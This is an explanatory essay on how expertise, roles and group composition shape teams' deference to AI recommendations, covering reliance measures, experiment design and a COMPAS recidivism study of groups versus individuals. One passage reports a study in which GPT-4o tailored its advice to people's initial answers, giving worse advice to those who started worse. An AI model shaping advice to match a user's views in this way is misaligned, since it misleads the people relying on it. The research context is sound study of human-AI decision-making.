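# How Expertise, Roles and Team Composition Affect Group Deference to AI

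## What it means for a group to defer to AI

Committees, flight crews and clinical teams increasingly make decisions with recommendations from AI systems. A group defers to the AI when it adopts the system's judgment because the system gave it, rather than because the members' own assessment supports it. Whether a group defers depends partly on the AI and partly on who is in the group, which members know the subject, and who is responsible for checking the recommendation. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on each of these factors, and the example of a hiring panel can illustrate the terms they use.

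A hiring panel interviews two finalists for a job as an accountant. The panel consists of the head of finance, who chairs it, a senior accountant and a human-resources officer. Based on the interviews alone, they agree that they prefer Applicant A. This preference is the panel's initial judgment. They then read a report from an AI screening tool, which has scored both applicants' CVs and test papers and recommends Applicant B. After reading the report, they offer B the job.

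### Agreement, reliance and trust

The panel deferred if its members changed their minds in those ten minutes because they reasoned that the tool had processed thousands of CVs and its judgment must be better than theirs. They did not defer if the report pointed to a weakness in A's tax paper, the accountant reread the paper and found the weakness, and the members weighed that evidence themselves. The offer letter is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether they deferred.

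If the panel had already preferred B, its agreement with the AI would not show any influence. When a group's choice matches the AI's recommendation, an observer cannot tell influence from independent agreement without a record of the group's initial judgment. For this reason, the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed workers the AI's recommendation only after they had made a choice. To tell deference from persuasion, a researcher also needs to know something about the discussion or the members' reasons.

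Most experiments measure reliance, the share of decisions in which the final answer matches the AI's. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, used it as their main measure for three-person groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Reliance is a behaviour, and it includes cases where people would have given the same answer without the AI.

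Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The human-resources officer may distrust the tool and still go along with it because the next interview starts in five minutes. A record of decisions is therefore better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire about trust.

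A group can defer to AI even when only one of its members does. If the chair wants A, the accountant wants B and the human-resources officer has no view, the officer may adopt the tool's recommendation, which then determines the group's decision. Chiang and colleagues found in their groups' chat logs that the AI served as a tiebreaker in this way.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

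Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI recommendations that a group follows in its final decisions, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that it rejects. If an AI tool recommends the worse applicant in 10 of 50 hires and the panel follows it in 6 of those 10, over-reliance is 60%. The other 40 hires don't affect this figure.

Neither figure shows that the AI caused an error. If the panel and the tool both favour the weaker applicant from the outset, the case counts as over-reliance even though the tool changed nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the definitions above or similar ones, and another ten counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Percentages from these two groups of studies cannot be compared directly.

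Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It describes how people reach a decision, whereas over-reliance describes the decision's outcome. In *Automation*, a NASA study from the 1990s, Skitka reported a simulated-flight experiment that shows this tendency. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map while steering. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenter told them that the aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aid also missed six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

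These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be right. They also handled more of the 100 events correctly than the students without it (88.7 against 83.7), so a tool can improve results overall and still cause errors that people would not have made without it. The participants were students who each worked alone, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

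### When deference is reasonable

A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is deferring, usually sensibly, and a group may have equally good reasons to follow an AI. Deferring changes the outcome only when the group and the AI disagree, so it helps only if the AI is right more often than the group in those cases.

The AI's overall accuracy does not establish whether a group should defer to it. For example, a panel of generalists and a panel of accountants might each make 100 choices between two finalists, using the same tool, which is right 80 times out of 100. This example assumes that later performance shows which applicant was better.

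| Outcome in 100 choices | Generalists | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and AI both right | 60 | 75 |
| Panel and AI both wrong | 10 | 5 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 20 | 5 |
| They disagree and the panel is right | 10 | 15 |
| Correct if the panel ignores the AI | 70 | 90 |
| Correct if the panel always follows the AI | 80 | 80 |

The generalists gain ten good hires by deferring and the accountants lose ten.

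Knowing both the panel's accuracy and the tool's would have given the right answer here, because the cases on which they agree add equally to both scores. But that comparison only shows whether it is better to follow the tool always or never. Suppose ten of the generalists' 30 disagreements with the tool concern applicants with foreign qualifications, and that on those ten the tool is right twice and the panel eight times. On the remaining 20, the tool is right 18 times. A panel that follows the tool except on foreign qualifications makes 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 good hires, more than it would by following the tool always or never. Skitka's flight aid is an extreme case, because every directive that contradicted the gauges was wrong, although 94% of its directives were correct.

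Philosophers disagree about whether people should attempt such exceptions at all. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should defer by default to an AI system with a demonstrated advantage, but withhold or revisit deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. For the hiring panel, the last might be a phone call with A's former manager. Lange rejects, for AI, the track-record argument against exceptions. According to that argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two can only lower accuracy. Lange replies that an AI system may lack information that its user holds, and a user impressed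 by its record may wrongly assume that it has already taken that information into account.

In each of those situations, the AI is probably less accurate than its record, but someone has to recognise the situation. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 binary decisions and a person who follows it on 7 of 10. Final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. If the overrides are random, expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, compared with 70% from always following the AI. Their equations imply that a group beats the AI only when it overrides more wrong recommendations than correct ones. The track-record argument therefore holds for a panel that cannot do this.

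Some groups can defer to AI well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on a guess, saw answers from two AI agents and then gave a final answer. The initial guesses were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. On about half the questions, the players had no answer or little confidence in one. They adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of these cases, which seems reasonable given how little they had to go on. The organisers had commissioned questions that play to different human and AI strengths, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in everyday work.

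### Expertise, roles and composition

Three team properties recur in the experiments. Expertise distribution is how task-relevant skill and information are divided among the members and the AI. Role clarity is how well members know who decides, who checks the AI and who is accountable for the result. Team composition is the team's size, its mix of backgrounds and ranks, and the number of AI systems on it.

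In the hiring panel, expertise distribution, role clarity and composition can each be changed, with some care, without changing the other two. Giving the applicants' marked test papers to all three members, instead of only to the accountant, changes the expertise distribution but keeps the same people and duties. Role clarity changes, with the same people and papers, if the instruction "decide together" is replaced by a written note requiring the human-resources officer to check the tool's recommendation against the files and the chair to sign the decision. Replacing the human-resources officer with a colleague who is two grades more junior, but has equal skill and identical duties, changes the composition.

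Most changes an organisation would make to a group alter several things at once. Suppose a researcher compares ordinary panels with panels that have a second accountant, introduced as "lead assessor". The panels with the extra accountant are larger, know more about accounting, and include a member everyone expects to do the checking. If they follow fewer wrong AI recommendations, any of these three differences could be the reason, so a company that trained its existing panel members in accounting might see no benefit.

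Rules for practice also combine numbers, expertise and roles. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, forbids organisations that use certain biometric identification systems from acting on a match, with some exceptions, unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. The rule may be sensible, but experience with it will not show which of the three makes a difference. Laboratory evidence on expertise is particularly thin, as Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers.

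### Noticing, speaking and listening

When the AI is wrong, the team will follow it unless someone detects the error and says so, and the others listen. Expertise, roles and composition could affect deference through any of these three steps.

Detection is difficult. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people a simulated hiring task with applicant scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Among those who received ethnically biased scores, about 60% reported no bias even when the researchers asked directly. Overall, people given biased scores altered them more often than people given unbiased ones, and those who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice the bias. Expertise bears most directly on this route. Role clarity matters too, since a member assigned to check has a reason to open the files, while three members who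 share the job may each leave it to the others (diffusion of responsibility).

A group member who notices the AI's error may still keep quiet. Nathan Meikle, who studies group problem solving, says in Niccum's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that a person may want to please the boss more than to get the right answer. For example, a junior accountant may not want to contradict a head of finance who likes the AI tool. Because rank is part of a group's composition, changing who sits on a panel can change how much it defers to AI, even if the members' knowledge stays the same.

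Speaking up has little effect if the rest of the group doesn't listen. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI agent that rephrased junior members' private messages and posted them to the group alongside its own counterarguments. Junior members wrote more, but they felt less safe and less influential, and senior members often discounted the agent's messages.

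How far others listen depends partly on the task. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, develop the idea of demonstrability, the conditions under which a group will choose a correct answer if any one member prefers it. *The more the merrier?* explains that when demonstrability is high, members who could not solve a problem still recognise the solution when they see it, so one correct member is enough. This applies to an arithmetic error in the tool's scoring, but not to a judgment that Applicant B will be difficult to work with, where the accountant may be right and still fail to persuade the group.

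Because all three steps must succeed, a large improvement in one may barely change the final decisions. Suppose the accountant is the only member able to correct the tool. She notices 80 of its 100 errors and mentions half of those, and her colleagues accept half of what she mentions. The group therefore corrects 20 errors, and its over-reliance is 80%. If training helped her notice all 100 and nothing else changed, over-reliance would fall only to 75%. An experiment that found such a small effect would not show that expertise is unimportant.

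Mistaken objections spread through a group in the same ways as correct ones. If the accountant confidently disputes a correct recommendation and the panel rejects it as a result, under-reliance rises. Any measure that makes it easier to challenge the AI therefore needs to be judged on its rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance.

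## Choosing the task and measuring deference

Researchers can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance only if they know which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They rarely know this for hiring decisions, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. An experiment on deference therefore uses a task with a known answer. The AI must get some cases wrong, and the researchers must record what the group thought before and after seeing the recommendation.

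### A task with a known answer

The correct answer can come from later events, as in the reoffending predictions that Chiang and colleagues studied, or from a calculation, such as which of ten routes is the most efficient. For other tasks, the standard is expert opinion. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) asked people to rank items in survival scenarios and scored their rankings against those of experts. A "wrong" answer on such a task is one that the experts disagree with, which is awkward in a study of expertise because a team of specialists may have good reasons to depart from the standard.

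The task also has to be hard enough that the group sometimes needs help, but not so hard that its members have no basis for an opinion. A pilot in which groups work without the AI will show how accurate they are on their own.

Group members also need some way to detect the AI's errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. A screening tool that undervalues foreign qualifications makes systematic errors, and an accountant who knows those qualifications can catch them. If an experiment included only random errors, expertise would probably make little difference to detection, even if it matters a great deal in practice.

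The number of possible answers also affects the analysis. A group that rejects a wrong recommendation in a yes-or-no task is automatically right, but a group choosing among ten routes can reject the AI's wrong route and pick another wrong one. Written output from a language model is even harder to analyze because it may be partly right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used reliance measures on classification tasks with fixed answers, where people either accept or reject the advice.

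### An AI that errs on a planned share of cases

If the AI is 95% accurate and each team judges 20 cases, each team will see about one error, which is very little evidence of how much that team over-relies on the AI. Researchers therefore often show participants more errors than the system would normally make.

One option is to use a real AI system and choose which cases participants see. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. The researchers selected eight reviews the model got right and eight it got wrong. Participants weren't told the model's accuracy and received no feedback during the main task, so they had little opportunity to learn how often it failed.

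The other way is to simulate the AI by writing its recommendations in advance, as seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Every team then receives the same advice on the same case, and the researcher can decide which errors it contains. For example, one error might concern tax law, which only the accountant knows, and another might be visible to everyone.

A script also keeps the advice independent of the group's opinion, which a live chatbot may not do. Koyuturk and colleagues had 60 people rank items, discuss their rankings with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and then submit final rankings. People with poorer initial rankings received poorer advice. For each additional item in a person's initial ranking that the experts had not chosen, the model's recommendations included about 0.25 more such items on average. If a researcher used a system like this to compare experts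 with novices, the novices would probably receive worse advice, so their final answers could be worse even if both groups followed the AI equally often.

A scripted AI leaves out much of what people do with a real system. A group cannot ask it to explain a surprising recommendation or reconsider it given new information unless the researcher has prepared a reply. The errors also reflect the researcher's idea of how an AI fails, so they may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Raees and Papangelis warn that both the simulated system and people's behaviour with it may be unrealistic.

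Both methods usually give the AI an unrealistic error rate, which can change how participants behave. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on less accurate ones. A study whose AI is wrong half the time may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a workplace where the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, particularly if participants discover how often it fails.

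### The initial judgment

The group should next judge each case without the AI, so that the researcher can tell whether the AI influenced the group or the group already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues add that skipping this step hides how well people distinguish correct from wrong advice.

In a group study, the researcher should record two judgments before introducing the AI. Members should first answer privately, so that the researcher knows each person's initial view, including that of anyone who is right but stays silent in the discussion. They should then discuss the case and agree on a joint answer. Without that joint answer, the researcher cannot tell whether a later change came from the discussion or from the AI.

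People's confidence is also worth measuring. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which a person's initial answer differed from the AI's. People were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58, adjusted for whether each answer was correct). Two equally skilled teams could therefore defer at different rates because one is more confident.

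Asking participants for an initial judgment has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody decides independently before the AI gives its advice. Anchoring could be stronger in a group, since members may not want to abandon a position they have just defended to colleagues. Raees and Papangelis nevertheless found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined collected an initial judgment.

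A comparison with people who never see the advice avoids this problem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing the requirements for default judgments, which are rulings against a party that has not responded to a lawsuit. It counted a response as over-reliance when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on an item that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. This kind of comparison shows the average effect of the advice, but not which decisions the advice changed. A researcher who can recruit more groups could use both designs and ask only half of the groups with AI for an initial judgment. The difference between the two halves would show how much asking for that judgment affects the result.

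### The recommendation, the discussion and the final decision

The researcher then shows the recommendation, normally to all members at once so that nobody can present it selectively to the others. The discussion that follows needs the same time limit and medium in every condition. The instructions should also state how the group reaches its final decision, because a lone dissenter can block a decision that must be unanimous but can be outvoted under majority rule.

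Researchers can also ask each member for a private answer after the group has decided, which takes little extra effort. If the human-resources officer votes with the panel for Applicant B but then privately chooses A, the AI has changed the group's decision without changing her mind, and she may have been deferring to the chair.

### Calculating the measures

Suppose a group judges 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The group's answers before and after the advice are as follows.

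| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Group agrees with the AI before the advice | 60 | 5 |
| Group agrees with the AI after the advice | 76 | 12 |
| Group correct before the advice | 60 | 15 |
| Group correct after the advice | 76 | 8 |

If the group never abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with, it switched to the AI's answer 23 times, 16 correctly and 7 wrongly. The usual measures all come from these counts.

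| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (reliance) | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 88/100 = 88% |
| Switching | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 23/35 = 66% |
| Over-reliance (O) | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance (U) | Correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations | 4/80 = 5% |
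| Relative AI reliance | Wrong initial answers changed to the AI's correct one ÷ cases where the group was initially wrong and the AI right | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct initial answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the group was initially right and the AI wrong | 8/15 = 53% |

The 60% over-reliance rate overstates the harm done by the AI's advice, because the group had already made 5 of those 12 errors by itself. The advice caused the other 7 but corrected 16, so accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. Without the initial judgments, the researcher would see only the 76 and the 12, and could not calculate switching or either relative measure.

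Even the figure of 7 assumes that the group would otherwise have kept its initial answers. A second discussion might have changed some of them without any advice. A control condition in which groups discuss each case twice, without the AI, would show how often that happens.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative measures, which leave out every case where the group and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also exclude these cases. In the example, wrong advice overturned 7 of the 15 correct initial answers, or 47%. Raees and Papangelis's appendix defines over-reliance as the same errors divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 7/35, or 20%. The same group's behaviour can therefore be reported as 60%, 47% or 20%, so comparing studies requires checking the formula each one uses.

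For a yes-or-no task, over-reliance and under-reliance determine the final accuracy. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

**Accuracy = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)**

The first term covers correct recommendations that the group follows, and the second covers wrong ones that it rejects. In the example, their sum is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. With more than two possible answers, the formula gives only an upper limit, because a group that rejects a wrong recommendation may still choose wrongly.

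Very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow half the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and they make the right decision in half the cases. One change to the system makes them follow only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, including every wrong one. Accuracy is 60% both times, but over-reliance is zero after the first change and 100% after the second.

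This is why a study should report results separately for correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

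Some published studies of yes-or-no tasks give only the AI's accuracy (p), the rate of agreement and the final accuracy, but the other figures can be calculated from these. The share of all cases in which the group followed a correct recommendation is (final accuracy + agreement + p − 1)/2. In the example, this is (0.84 + 0.88 + 0.80 − 1)/2 = 0.76, or 76 of the 100 cases. Dividing by p shows that the group followed 95% of correct recommendations. The other 12 agreements were with wrong recommendations.

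### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a group can move part of the way towards the AI. Weight of advice measures how far it moves:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)**

Suppose a panel first estimates that a job requires a salary of £40,000, the AI suggests £50,000 and the panel settles on £46,000. The panel has moved £6,000 of the £10,000 towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the panel ignored the advice, 1 means that it adopted the AI's figure, and a negative value means that it moved away from that figure. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix, so a formula copied from there would give the wrong weight.

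The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A panel that starts at £49,900, sees advice of £50,000 and ends at £50,200 has a weight of advice of 3, although its estimate rose by only £300.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers measured how people use human advice long before they studied advice from AI. Weight of advice and switching measure how much people change their answers after receiving advice, but not whether they were right to change them. Researchers can get closer to assessing this by comparing the weight that groups give to accurate and inaccurate estimates.

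### How the task can change the result

The task alone can produce large differences in these measures. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 128 pairs of people plan three trips each, choosing the most efficient of ten routes for each trip. Members first chose a route alone and then discussed their choices in a chat. The pair then saw an AI's suggestion, which was wrong on one of the three trips, and agreed on a final route.

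The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions that varied the task's complexity and uncertainty. Simpler trips had four constraints, such as travel time and fare, and complex ones had eight. Pairs in the low-uncertainty conditions had exact information about factors such as traffic and weather, while those in the high-uncertainty conditions had only ranges or probabilities.

| | Four constraints | Eight constraints | Exact information | Ranges or probabilities |
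|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' initial accuracy | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final accuracy | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Pairs' agreement with the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |

Complexity and uncertainty both reduced accuracy. The paper's abstract also links them to greater disagreement with the AI, but only uncertainty had a statistically significant effect on disagreement. The difference for complexity was small (p = 0.06).

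Agreement is hard to interpret here because the AI was right on only 67% of trips, so a pair that got every trip right would have agreed with it only 67% of the time. The 65% agreement among pairs with exact information was therefore close to ideal. Out of every 100 trips, these pairs were right on 91 and the AI was wrong on about 33, so they must have followed at least 58 (91 − 33) of its 67 correct suggestions and rejected no more than 9. The pairs with uncertain information agreed with the AI on only 43 trips in 100, so they rejected at least 24 of the 67 correct suggestions. Uncertainty clearly increased under-reliance, and these pairs, who were right on 51% of trips, would have done better if they had always followed the AI.

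Salimzadeh and Gadiraju credit the AI's advice with improving accuracy because the pairs' final answers were 3 to 7 percentage points better than the individuals' initial ones. But the pairs talked before they saw the advice, and the comparison does not include a joint answer given after they talked and before they saw it. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from the conversation.

To measure how expertise affects deference, a hospital would have to give its specialist and general teams the same cases. Suppose it finds that specialist teams agree with a diagnostic AI in 43% of their usual cases and general teams in 65%. The specialists' lower agreement may reflect their cases rather than greater resistance to AI, because specialists usually receive the more uncertain ones. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju found a gap of this size between pairs who differed only in the information they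 had.

The same caution applies to comparisons between studies. An experiment with groups and another with individuals may reach different results because one used harder cases. The experiment with pairs had no condition in which people worked alone throughout, so by itself it cannot show whether uncertainty affects pairs more than individuals. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024) varied the same two features in a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, so it is a much closer comparison than a study of medical images would be.

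Giving experts and novices the same cases only partly solves the problem for the relative measures. Experts make fewer initial errors than novices, and the errors they do make tend to be on the hardest cases. Relative AI reliance covers only cases that the team initially got wrong, so the experts' figure will come from harder cases than the novices'. A fairer analysis compares how experts and novices responded after making the same initial error on the same case.

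### What chat logs and recordings add

Counting decisions cannot show whether a group deferred to the AI or was persuaded by it, but a chat log can help. If one of the seven harmful switches in the 100-case example came with the message "the AI says no, so let's go with no", the group probably deferred. If the message was instead "the AI is right about the second invoice, I've just checked it", a member had looked at the evidence and misread it. Researchers can classify the reasons members give for each switch, ideally without knowing which condition the group was in.

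Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not analyse their pairs' messages, which limits how well they can explain why pairs with uncertain information took longer to decide after seeing the advice (108 seconds on average, compared with 91). These pairs might have spent the extra time checking the AI's route or defending their own. The researchers also logged participants' map use and found it similar in all conditions, so there was no sign that uncertainty led people to look up more information.

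Records of a discussion can also show at which stage a group went wrong. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups choosing between candidates in discussions guided by a language model. The study classified members' messages by their function and worked out how many members had enough information by the end to identify the best candidate. More of the important information came out when the model assisted the group as a whole than when it assisted members individually. With individual assistance, however, nearly every group in which at least one member had reason to prefer the best candidate chose that candidate. Counting only correct votes would not have separated these two effects.

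Video captures changes in who speaks and who acts. For *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (2025), Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues filmed 14 anaesthesia teams, each with one doctor and one nurse, during a simulated life-threatening reaction to anaesthesia. Half of the teams used a prototype decision support system. With the system, nurses took a more active part in the diagnosis and teams made decisions in more similar ways. The researchers also saw friction between the system's analytical approach and the clinicians' intuitive one. Seven teams in each condition are too few to estimate reliably how often such changes occur, but the recordings gave the researchers specific behaviours to look for in a larger study.

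A transcript doesn't show when a member silently adopts the AI's answer, but comparing her private answers from before and after the discussion can reveal this. A member who does speak may give a reason that occurred to her only after she had decided, so a log of which files she opened, and when, is better evidence than her explanation.

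## Comparing groups with individuals

Organisations often ask several people to review an AI's recommendation in the hope that one of them will catch its mistakes. Only a few experiments have tested whether this works by comparing groups with individuals who see the same cases and advice, and their results conflict. Groups followed wrong advice more often than individuals in one experiment, less often in another and about equally often in a third.

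### Predicting whether defendants will reoffend

Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, together with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, whose members discussed each case in a chatroom and could not move on until they all chose the same answer.

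Everyone began with eight practice cases and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on 62.5% of these cases and the average participant on 63.1%, so participants had little reason to think the tool was better than they were. Each individual or group then judged six more defendants, drawn from a pool of 30, without feedback. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in that pool. Each participant earned 40 cents per correct answer.

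| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched COMPAS (reliance) | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong predictions followed (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct final answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), but the other three differences were. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They followed 76% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for individuals.

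The experiment did not collect initial judgments, so some of this agreement could have occurred without the predictions. A pilot study provides a rough baseline: people who judged the same 30 defendants without seeing the predictions were right 47.5% of the time and agreed with COMPAS 42.3% of the time. These figures imply that they matched about 41% of its correct predictions and 44% of its wrong ones. The groups' rates of 76% and 68% are so much higher that COMPAS must have influenced them.

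Participants also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Group members were significantly more confident than individuals only when they had correctly overridden a prediction (4.09 against 3.81). This may be because a group tended to override COMPAS only when one of its members felt sure.

After learning the outcomes, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame for each decision. For correct decisions, group members gave COMPAS 0.96 of an equal share of the credit, and individuals gave it 0.89. Group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed it for wrong decisions, even though groups had made more wrong decisions by following it.

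Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White defendants, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. Groups had the smaller gap even though they relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders more often than White ones (44.4% against 11.1% in the pool). The accuracy gap was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly, so the result needs replicating.

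Assignment to work alone or in a group was not fully random. Twenty-two of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups but worked alone because their groups did not form within five minutes. People who arrived when few others were online may differ from the rest, although the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in the practice cases.

### When following more advice helps

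The formula from the previous section shows how these habits would affect accuracy with a better or worse AI. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

**Groups: 0.76p + 0.32(1 − p)**

**Individuals: 0.63p + 0.47(1 − p)**

Groups and individuals are equally accurate when the AI is right in about 54% of cases. Above that level, groups gain more accuracy from following extra correct advice than they lose from following extra wrong advice. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, just above this level, which explains why groups and individuals were about equally accurate.

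If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same rates would make groups about 72% accurate and individuals about 61%. The groups' greater reliance on the AI, which counts against them in the over-reliance figures, would then be a clear advantage. Both would still be much less accurate than someone who always followed the AI.

The rates would probably change, however. After practising with an AI that was nearly always right, individuals would presumably follow it more often, leaving less room for groups to follow it more than individuals do. The calculation shows only that an experiment with an AI barely better than a coin toss cannot establish whether group review improves accuracy in general.

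### A vote among people who never met

A group can follow wrong advice more often than its average member even without discussion, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. Researchers can estimate how much of the difference comes from voting alone by comparing real groups with nominal groups, which combine the answers of people who never interacted.

Suppose three people each follow wrong advice with a probability of 0.53, the rate for individuals in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. If they decide independently, the probability that at least two of them follow it is:

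**3 × 0.53² × 0.47 + 0.53³ ≈ 0.54**

The real groups followed 68% of wrong predictions, so a simple vote accounts for very little of their extra over-reliance.

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to follow every wrong prediction. In practice, some wrong predictions are more plausible than others, and people will tend to make mistakes about the same defendants. Allowing for this changes the result less than one might expect. If individuals follow 53% of wrong predictions on average, a majority of three cannot follow more than about 60%, however the plausible and implausible ones are mixed. (It reaches that limit when three-quarters of people follow some of the wrong predictions and nobody follows the others.)

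Sampling error matters more, because the 53% comes from 93 people who each saw only a few wrong predictions. The true rate could be as high as 60%, in which case a majority vote among three people would follow 65% of wrong predictions, close to the groups' actual rate.

The two-person groups also complicate the comparison. Some members dropped out and the researchers removed others for inactivity, leaving 43 pairs and 49 groups of three. A pair that disagrees has no majority, and two independent people would disagree on half of the wrong predictions. Pairs would follow 53% of wrong predictions if they settled these disagreements by coin toss, and 78% if they always settled them in the AI's favor.

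The table compares the real groups with a simple majority of three and with a mixture of 49 trios and 43 pairs. In the mixture, trios vote and divided pairs go with the AI.

| | Individuals | Majority of three | Trios vote, divided pairs follow the AI | Real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed | 53% | 54% | 65% | 68% |
| Correct predictions followed | 63% | 69% | 77% | 76% |

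The mixture comes close to the real results for both correct and wrong predictions. Groups may therefore have relied more on COMPAS because it gave divided pairs a way to agree, without members persuading each other that it was right. Other explanations might fit the same four numbers, and trios could also have used COMPAS to settle disagreements. Analysing pairs and trios separately would help test the explanation based on divided pairs, which predicts that most of the extra reliance came from pairs.

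### The AI as tiebreaker

The chat logs show that some groups did use COMPAS in this way. Members of one group disagreed about whether a man who had stolen a car would reoffend. One thought he might but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. A third then wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first member said he would go along with the others.

A group with one confident member could behave very differently. In another chat, one member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted the defendant would reoffend. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile. The others agreed, and the group overrode the prediction.

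Based on chats like these, Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the AI's recommendation when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees with it. This would explain why groups overrode COMPAS less often than individuals but were more confident when they were right to override it. Weak and conflicting opinions were probably common. In the pilot study, for 80% of the defendants, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority, and average confidence was only 3.61 out of 5.

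A bot also opened every chat by stating the tool's prediction, and many groups began by discussing whether they agreed with it. Some members later reposted the prediction to remind the others, while other groups never mentioned it. The researchers give examples of these behaviours but no counts, so it is clear from the logs that tiebreaking happened, but not how much of the extra reliance it caused.

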